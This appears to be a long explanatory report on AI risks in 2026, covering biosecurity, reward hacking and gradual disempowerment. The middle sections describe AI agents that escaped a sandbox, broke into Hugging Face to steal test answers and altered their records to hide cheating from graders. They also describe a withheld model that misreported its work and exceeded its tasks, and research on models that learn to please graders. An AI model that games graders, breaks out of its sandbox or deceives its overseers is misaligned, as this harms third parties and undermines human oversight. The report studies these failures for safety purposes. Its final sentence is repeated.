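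Olvera's seven-step plan shows why the difference could be large. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at one step from 50% to 90%. For a novice with a 50% chance at each of the other six steps, the plan's overall success rate rises by less than one percentage point. For an expert with a 95% chance at each of the other six, it rises from 37% to 66%. Trials with expert teams would be much harder to run than the novice trial, according to METR (2026), because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

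The result may not hold for newer models either. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chat logs and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. Of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method, and 12 of those succeeded. Their success rate at the hands-on part was therefore 41%, not the 21% that the original count implied.

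Mistaken AI advice explains part of the gap. If all 60 had made the right choices and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models match or beat experts at biology tasks done on a computer. A repeat of the trial would probably find a larger benefit.

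How much larger depends on what researchers call tacit knowledge, the skills people can learn only by practice. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn from someone more experienced and through many small failures. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that some forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak form of security. The trial offers some support for both views. Hardly anyone finished the core tasks, but more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, a skill that was supposed to depend on personal teaching. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, so people can learn some of these skills from videos.

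### Checking orders for DNA

Ordinary safeguards can still stop an attacker who knows how to make a biological weapon. Laboratories often buy synthetic DNA from companies, which can check both the requested sequence and the customer. American companies began to develop such screening after scientists synthesised a virus in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that most responsible companies already screen orders, but that they may lose business to competitors that don't.

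On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

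The policy doesn't cover companies, private laboratories or individuals without federal money, and an attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant. Suppliers may screen everybody, but the policy doesn't require it. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, an article for a Chinese science newspaper, reports that American biosecurity experts broadly approve of the policy but complain that the agency in charge may not get enough money, that machines already in use aren't covered, and that synthetic DNA isn't the only route to a dangerous germ.

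Bills in both houses of Congress would extend nucleic acid synthesis screening beyond federally funded buyers. In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), many scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory rules. American rules could also influence foreign suppliers that want to sell in the United States, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026).

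*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030. A second goal is that attackers can't tell which suppliers might let an order through. Screening by 80% of suppliers would do little to stop an attacker who knew which suppliers were in the other 20%.

### Manageable but not managed

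If an attack succeeds, society's defences are the same as for a natural epidemic. Health agencies can look for unusual diseases in hospital samples and sewage. If cases double every four days, finding an outbreak 12 days sooner lets the response start with an eighth as many cases. Masks and other protective equipment work before anyone has identified the germ. If each infected person would otherwise infect 2.5 others, an outbreak shrinks once these measures prevent more than 60% of infections.

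Vaccines take longer. Regulators authorised the first widely tested COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was very fast by past standards, but millions of people had already been infected.

These defences cost far less than a pandemic. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, quotes a 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world's economy. The report put the cost of adequate preparation at $1–2 per person a year in most countries, which comes to $8–16 billion a year for eight billion people. Five per cent of the world economy in 2019 was more than $4 trillion, enough to pay for over 250 years of preparation even at the higher price.

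Since the 2009 flu pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions have recommended specific improvements to pandemic preparedness, but countries never carried out most of them. Even after COVID-19, governments funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think the root cause is that voters reward politicians for spending on relief but not on preparation.

A risk can therefore be manageable, in the sense that affordable tools would greatly reduce it, and still go unmanaged. Many of public health's tools against biological risk exist mainly as recommendations, which weakens the argument that these tools make special attention to biological risk from AI unnecessary.

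### Restricting models or preparing for outbreaks

Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless want to concentrate on resilience, society's ability to absorb a harm and recover. They see AI as an amplifier of existing risks and object to treating biological weapons as an AI safety problem that improving models' behavior could solve. Vaccine factories and stocks of masks are useful wherever a disease comes from, so money spent on them will still have helped against natural epidemics if fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University also argues for spending more on vaccines and hospitals, but she considers DNA screening necessary as well.

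The case for restricting models is that preparation takes years and reduces harm only after people start to fall ill. A company can install a filter without waiting for governments to fund hospitals. METR advises developers to build filters before a trial shows an urgent need, since good ones take months to develop and early use helps reduce mistaken refusals.

The two approaches act at different stages of an attack, so neither has to be perfect. Suppose restrictions on models halve the number of people who can attempt an attack, screening stops half of the remaining attempts, and preparation halves the deaths from each success. If the three work independently, expected deaths fall by seven-eighths. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND also warns that no single safeguard is enough. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will study both how to speed up vaccine research and how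 to prevent misuse. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million.

Open-weight models are the hardest to restrict because anyone can remove their safeguards. METR proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, on the assumption that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a danger. METR accepts that this does not work for a release that nobody can reverse. Being unable to rule out a danger should therefore be a stronger reason to delay releasing an open-weight model than it was for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic could have changed or withdrawn.

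But each open release also makes the next one look safer. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a trial that tested whether its new model, Beam, helped novices with planning more than Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, did. The trial was too small to give a statistically significant result, and it didn't test whether the plans would work in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

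Restrictions on closed models can also push legitimate researchers towards open ones. In bede.im's small test, Claude Opus 5.5 refused a scientist's question about a method for analysing patients' samples. Four open-weight models answered it, and an expert graded the best two answers above an earlier Claude model's. The filter would not have stopped anyone willing to download one of the open models from getting an answer.

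Before an open release, developers can reduce the danger by removing weapons-related material from the training data, testing what the model can do after being deliberately retrained for harm, and withholding it if it proves dangerous. Once a capable model is public, the remaining defences are outside the computer, such as screening DNA orders. A DNA supplier can refuse an order whichever model the customer used, but suppliers that sell only to private customers in the United States still have no federal duty to screen orders.

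## Unauthorised actions by AI agents and the automation of AI research

A biological attack requires a person who wants to commit one, but in July 2026 AI agents broke into a company's computers without being asked. The cause was a fault that researchers had known about for at least ten years.

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would have raced well. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It drove in circles there to keep hitting them, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20% higher than human players on average without finishing the course.

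Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI agent scores well on a task's measure of success without doing the task as intended. This does little harm when the task is a boat race.

### Why the same fault does more damage now

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader mistakenly gives a shortcut a high score, training reinforces it just as it would a real solution.

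The harm a shortcut does depends on the agent's abilities and what it can access. The boat could only go round in circles, but an agent that writes and runs code can alter a test, look for the answers online or break into the machine that holds them. If each new generation of models cheated half as often but each case did ten times the damage, the total damage would grow fivefold per generation.

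OpenAI's technical report on the July break-in gives examples from the training that preceded it. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and got full credit. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it, on a website that offered no way to set the time. The agent took administrator control of the machine, changed the time and was rewarded too. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, but it finds them hard to distinguish from the clever shortcuts that developers often want an agent to discover.

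### Models that learn to please the grader

Beyond individual tricks, a model could learn a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that is trying to do what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by giving copies of the same model opposite false beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The models were versions of OpenAI's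 o3 from different points in one training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, beliefs about the grader came to influence the model's behaviour more during training, while beliefs that set users against developers influenced it about as much as before. This suggests that later versions were not simply more impressionable. Cheating also seems to strengthen the influence of beliefs about the grader. In a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, the grader's supposed wishes shifted behaviour by 86 points on average, compared with 33 in the ordinary version.

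The o3 run was for capability only and included no safety training, so these figures don't describe the product customers used. The strength of the trend also varied from test to test. The finding is worrying mainly because it implies that developers' usual remedy for misbehaviour, training the model on more varied examples, would not work on a model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward. Such a model gets full marks on every example, so training has nothing to correct. Højmark and colleagues used documents rather than telling the model directly what its grader liked because capable models may recognise such a statement as a test. When they tried a direct version on GPT-5.5, the model treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer.

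### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of what followed, was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran the tests in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to have no internet connection.

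The agents got out, inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions to their test, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July to get them. They ran code on 41 of the worker systems that process its datasets, obtained internal passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. According to OpenAI (2026), they also used one account on each of four other services, with passwords that were already exposed on the internet. They used two of these accounts to relay or store material and only read the other two. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

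Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, calling the attack "different from anything we had handled before". OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a worried customer asking whether the attacker had taken any of its data. It connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a day after an alarm about odd activity inside its research systems.

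OpenAI had missed earlier chances to respond. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July agents overloaded a shared internal service until it failed. OpenAI repaired the damage and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. The company accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

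OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concluded that the agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The technical report attributes the actions to reward hacking, made worse by tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that had longer to work were also more likely to join in.

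OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating had become more common during the training runs behind the break-in. The agents had also tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, for example by erasing or altering their own records. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the records its graders and monitors relied on, and there was little sign that the agents had tried to fool people.

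### The pause and the cancelled release

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced the pause on 18 August, it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it looked for evidence from smaller runs that the models would behave. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. It had also just found that its Astra model might have Critical hacking ability.

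The main new safeguard is automated monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing it covers. It checks what models do and the reasoning they write down as they work. The technical report estimates that this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI let the test continue after an alert in June, so a new rule for responding to alerts may matter more than the alerts themselves. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false.

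Pausing work on one class of models slows a company less than the word "pause" suggests, because computing can move to other models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that in the week after the company restricted work on Astra on 7 August, the computing used to train Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of what was freed. Other companies also kept working. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevent the kinds of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. It also notes that every major AI laboratory had recently reported cyber incidents.

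On 28 September, OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model deceived users more than its predecessor did, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and it went beyond its assigned tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

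This ordinary product fix worked before any customer was affected, but it left the underlying problem unsolved. OpenAI expects to use the model's base for more reinforcement learning and for new GPT-6 models, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). If Højmark and colleagues are right, further training could remove the deception, or it could teach the model which deceptions the graders look for. OpenAI plans research into what caused the faults, which would help it tell these outcomes apart.

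### Three readings of the same incident

One reading is that OpenAI's security was bad. Breakthrough Journal points out that the agents had impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing and a poorly secured sandbox, that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its standard safeguards, and that training had rewarded undetected cheating. The agents then used methods that human hackers have used for decades. The article compares such tests to flights that push prototype aircraft until something fails. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models with reasonable safeguards.

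OpenAI's experiments give this reading some support. In a test it built after the incident, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and software that surround its commercial products. But if one run in 20 went wrong without these additions, about one in 2,000 would still go wrong with them. A company running a million such tasks a day would then have about 500 cases daily.

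Breakthrough Journal also calls the idea of misalignment incoherent, because people apply it both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions. The word does cover too much, but the break-in is a clear case of misalignment, because OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the problems and they tried to steal the answers.

Another reading is that the break-in was an early sign of loss of control. Ajeya Cotra, who helped METR investigate the incident, had described this worry in a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She argued that training by reward would teach capable models to do whatever scores well, and that a sufficiently capable one could score best by taking control of the scoring away from people. Platformer wrote that Cotra's account of the break-in helped start a new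 argument about whether lawmakers should speed up work on ways to slow frontier development. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* supports the same reading. The organisation, which has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, accepts that the recent incidents did no significant damage but expects that later ones could.

Boaz Barak's idea of "bounded misalignment" falls between these. He argued on Windows on Theory, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, that current models' failures stay connected to the task. A model may follow the letter of an instruction but miss its purpose, or it may break rules any user would want it to keep in order to finish the task. In his view, it doesn't pretend to work on the task while secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

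If Barak is right, developers can use AI to monitor AI. If each monitoring model misses one bad action in five and the monitors fail independently, three of them together would miss fewer than one in 100. But if the monitors shared a hidden goal with the model they were monitoring, none of the three would report its bad actions, and adding a fourth would not help.

The break-in mostly fits his description, because the agents broke in to look for test answers. It fits less well that agents working on separate tasks helped one another, and OpenAI found that messages from other agents had diverted some of them from their own goals. This falls far short of a shared plan against people, but it weakens the assumption that a monitor and the model it watches will never cooperate.

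The three readings predict different things, so further tests could help choose between them:

- If the problem was poor security, then better sandboxes and ordinary product safeguards should keep incidents rare even as models improve. A rising rate under the same safeguards would count against this reading, and GPT-6.1 Astra, which went beyond its instructions more than its predecessor did, is a point against it.
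- If misalignment is bounded, agents should stop once they have finished their task. Testers could give them solvable problems, leave unrelated passwords or spare computing within reach, and see whether they take any. They could also check whether a model reports the misconduct of another copy of itself.
- If control is slipping, agents should pursue the same aim across unrelated tasks, hide from people as well as from graders, or resist shutdown. OpenAI has reported none of these from the break-in.

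A model capable of hiding its aims might pass the last of these tests. Barak concedes that evaluations for scheming will get harder as models improve, and he wants developers to monitor models throughout training to catch the first attempts. Early attempts are likely to be clumsy, as in the middle stage of Jan Kulveit's steep slope. The agents' failed attempts to mislead OpenAI's graders look very much like that stage.

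On present evidence, Barak best explains why the agents acted as they did, and Breakthrough Journal explains why they got as far as they did. Neither account is very reassuring about more capable models. Barak thinks bounded misalignment could be extremely harmful in high-stakes work, and his main example is AI that does AI research.

### How automated research could make change sudden

Until recently, the speed of AI progress depended on people, who had the ideas, wrote the code and ran the experiments. If models take over that work, each generation helps build the next, and progress can accelerate.

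If a new generation of AI models takes 12 months, and each one cuts the time needed for the next by 20%, ten generations would take about four and a half years instead of ten, and the last six would arrive within about 18 months. Any harm that depends on capability would speed up too. A risk could look gradual for three years, with time to study each model before the next came out, and then grow too fast for regulators to keep up in the fourth.

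Bottlenecks limit how much automation can speed up AI research. To reach the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical threshold, a generation of model improvement would have to take four weeks instead of about 20. Agents would have to do 80% of the work to reach that speed, even if they did their share instantly.

| Share of the work that agents do instantly | Weeks per generation | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
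| 50% | 10 | 2 times |
| 80% | 4 | 5 times |
| 90% | 2 | 10 times |
| 95% | 1 | 20 times |

The table overstates the speed, because agents take time to work and experiments need computers that are already busy. But the pattern it shows is probably right. Automating the first half of the work only doubles the pace, and going from 90% to 95% doubles it again. As in the 20-step task, most of the effect comes at the end, when agents become able to do the last few difficult steps.

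OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) pointed out that some of the rise may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to hand over.

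These numbers are far from the Critical threshold, and they measure tasks rather than the time between model generations. The lower threshold, High, which compares a model's help with a mid-career engineer's, looks much closer. In a small internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer's help plus a 2024 model, though this isn't quite the comparison used in the threshold.

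People still supply most of the ideas in AI research. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Infobae reports that one researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead of agents in developing ideas for long, while others complained that agents lack research taste and produce low-quality work that needs close checking.

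### Will misalignment grow or shrink?

Windows on Theory also considers what happens to misalignment when AI systems help build their successors. Barak treats misalignment as a single quantity that changes continuously, which he admits is a simplification. He expects it either to grow or to shrink, because staying exactly level would take a remarkable coincidence. Two made-up rates show how much the outcome depends on whether it grows or shrinks.

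| Generations | Each has 0.8 times the misalignment of the last | Each has 1.25 times the misalignment of the last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% of the start | 1.25 times the start |
| 5 | 33% | 3.1 times |
| 10 | 11% | 9.3 times |

After one generation, the two cases are close enough that developers might not be able to distinguish them with noisy tests. After ten generations, the second case has about 87 times as much misalignment as the first. The developers would have nearly four years to find out which case they were in if each generation took 20 weeks, and about nine months if each took four weeks.

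Barak is optimistic that developers can make misalignment shrink as capability grows, which he thinks will take investment and careful execution more than new discoveries. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Over single training runs, o3 became more responsive to its grader and the Hugging Face agents cheated more, and GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than the model before it. But OpenAI detected the problem in Astra and withheld the model. It has also moved staff to work on misalignment, and its recorded work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September.

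Developers depend on monitoring to see which way things are going, and one of their main tools is getting weaker. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the company can rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning (reported in Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Advanced models can manipulate that text, and some can finish complex tasks without writing any. Højmark and colleagues saw a related gap between o3's written reasoning and its behaviour. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the model reasoned openly about its grader in at most 32% of cases but acted to please it in at least 39%.

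Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share a safety standard. He thinks the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence. Kahn calls this circular because the proposed defence against powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument would be stronger if OpenAI knew how to keep such models aligned while they improved themselves, but the company wrote the same week that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" there.

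The checks that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra happen just before release. A model that does research inside OpenAI starts work before then, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was never going to be released. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring for every use with tools, including everyday research.

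## Slow loss of jobs, institutions and human influence

OpenAI was able to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra because its testers had found specific faults in the model and the company could decide alone not to release it. A slow harm may never give anyone a decision like that. Paul Christiano, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and a group led by Jan Kulveit have each argued that AI could gradually weaken the people and institutions that would need to correct such harms. Their arguments cast doubt on the common assumption that a gradual harm leaves time to notice and correct it.

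### Getting what people can measure

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out his version in *What failure looks like* (2019), which starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because nobody can quickly measure whether her victory would lead to the kind of society he wants. Similarly, police can count reported crimes more easily than crimes they prevented.

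AI systems trained by trial and error are very good at pursuing measurable goals, so Christiano expects them to widen this gap. A company that uses AI to raise profits may eventually find that manipulating customers and capturing regulators works best. A police force that wants fewer complaints may find ways to suppress them. This is reward hacking, as with the CoastRunners boat, but on the scale of a society. For a while people notice and choose better measures. As the systems grow more complicated, people need AI to find the bad measures too, and that AI is also pursuing something measurable.

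There may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People would get richer for a while, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

The second half of Christiano's argument describes a sudden collapse. Training may produce some systems that seek influence, because scoring well is a way to gain it. Such systems would behave helpfully until society depended on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. A war or a serious cyberattack could then start the collapse. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. This makes it harder to rely on ordinary institutions, because each successful repair removes some of the evidence that a larger failure is coming.

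He said in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, that people might be unable to turn back once they had handed most work to something like 100 billion AI workers. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop them from trying.

### Many small shocks

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, compares two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Under her "decisive" hypothesis, one abrupt event causes the catastrophe, typically after someone builds a superintelligent system with the wrong goal. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event, possibly a modest one, causes an irreversible collapse.

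She uses systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance starts, spreads, grows and pushes a whole system past a tipping point. A superintelligent system would be a single, unchecked source of disturbance with access to almost everything. In the accumulative case, many separate AI systems each disturb one part of society, and the effects reinforce one another where those parts connect. For example, if a government responds to unrest with AI surveillance, citizens may resist, and the government may then watch them more closely, weakening democratic institutions.

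Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and corporate resistance to taxes has prevented an adequate basic income. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and attackers can reach power grids through insecure household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Unstable markets crash, people who trust nobody riot, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts turn into larger wars. A society in better condition might have recovered from the same blackout.

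One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide. But economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

### Why institutions serve people

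Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence even without a power-seeking AI or a sudden catastrophe. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They think a larger reason is that these systems can't run without people. A company that ignored human wants would have few customers and no staff. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century.

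Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The need for educated workers and a willing army gave states a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Political scientists use the term "rentier states" for states that live on income such as oil revenue. These states need less from their citizens, so they tend to be less responsive to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI for policing would be in a similar position, but its police force would be much stronger.

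Cultural harm has had a similar limit, because an ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with their communities. An ideology that AI systems created and spread wouldn't need healthy human followers to survive.

Competition speeds up this process. A firm or army that requires human approval for every decision may lose to one that doesn't. People also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes AI more likely to take them over. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be rich but have little say in what the economy produces or the state does. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

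Institutions fail differently in each account. In Christiano's, they keep scoring well on measures that no longer track what they were meant to. In Kasirzadeh's, they weaken gradually until they collapse. In Kulveit and colleagues', they may work better than ever, but for purposes that have little to do with people.

### When damage weakens repair

All three accounts describe the same threat to the ordinary means of managing AI. Liability needs independent courts, regulation needs a legislature that listens to voters, and product fixes usually need customers whose money matters. If AI weakens those institutions, society also loses its tools for dealing with AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that one institution can weaken itself by rescuing another. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, those people will depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes.

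A toy model shows how much it matters whether damage weakens institutions' ability to repair themselves. Suppose a society's institutions start with 100 points of capacity, and AI-related harms remove a fixed number of points each year. Before the next year's harms, the institutions repair part of the accumulated damage. In the first version, they always repair half. In the second, the share they repair is proportional to their capacity, from 50% at 100 points to 30% at 60 points.

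| Capacity after | 14 points lost a year, repair stays at half | 12 points lost a year, repair weakens | 14 points lost a year, repair weakens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 86 | 82 | 77 |
| 10 years | 86 | 77 | 67 |
| 20 years | 86 | 73 | 50 |
| 25 years | 86 | 73 | 33 |
| 28 years | 86 | 73 | 6 |

Incomplete recovery alone doesn't cause collapse. If institutions always repair half of the damage, their capacity settles at 86. If damage also weakens repair, they can never restore more than 12.5 points in a year. A society that loses 12 points a year therefore levels off, while one that loses 14 eventually loses everything. The society losing 14 points takes 20 years to lose the first half of its capacity and only nine to lose the rest.

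The timing of reform matters too. If the society in the last column cut its yearly loss from 14 points to 12 after ten years, it would recover slightly and then hold steady. The same reform after 20 years would be just too late. The numbers are invented, and real institutions can learn from a crisis and come out stronger. But the model shows that a harm can build up gradually and still have a threshold that is hard to see from the early years.

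### Young workers and entry-level jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no widespread job loss from AI in American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, while employment in less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace, and this gap was 15% a year earlier. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

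Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Brynjolfsson worries about a labour market that keeps overall employment steady while "quietly closing the on-ramp", according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*. This kind of harm is hard for ordinary institutions to address, because someone who was never hired has no dismissal to challenge.

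Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it appeared before ChatGPT, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued in January that the diagnosis was flawed. Two findings support AI as a cause. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the declines came mainly in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks.

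*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among American graduates in the summer of 2026. Both findings can be right, since a graduate who works in a restaurant because they can't find an accounting job isn't counted as unemployed.

France shows a similar pattern. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. But the number of young people leaving such jobs also fell. The study, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI heavily and other firms. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les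 métiers exposés* reports that the study measured AI use only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap appeared. The study therefore can't establish cause either.

The Canadian evidence points more clearly to other causes. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that, up to December 2025, employment generally grew both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that were not. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) reports that the weakness in Canada's youth job market is concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate had passed 20% by mid-2026. It attributes part of that weakness to a slowing economy. Teenagers are unlikely to compete for the accounting and programming jobs that AI most affects.

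Together, these studies make it likely that employers in at least two countries have slowed entry-level hiring in jobs exposed to AI. AI is a plausible but unproven cause. The studies don't show that people as a group are losing economic influence.

### Customer service jobs and labour's share of income

Customer service is a good test of AI's effect on jobs because chatbots do much the same work. Here too, employment in the United States has fallen among young workers. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that employment of older workers in the same occupation has stayed fairly stable or grown.

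In the United States, employment of young customer service workers has fallen. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that employment of older workers in the same occupation has stayed fairly stable or grown.

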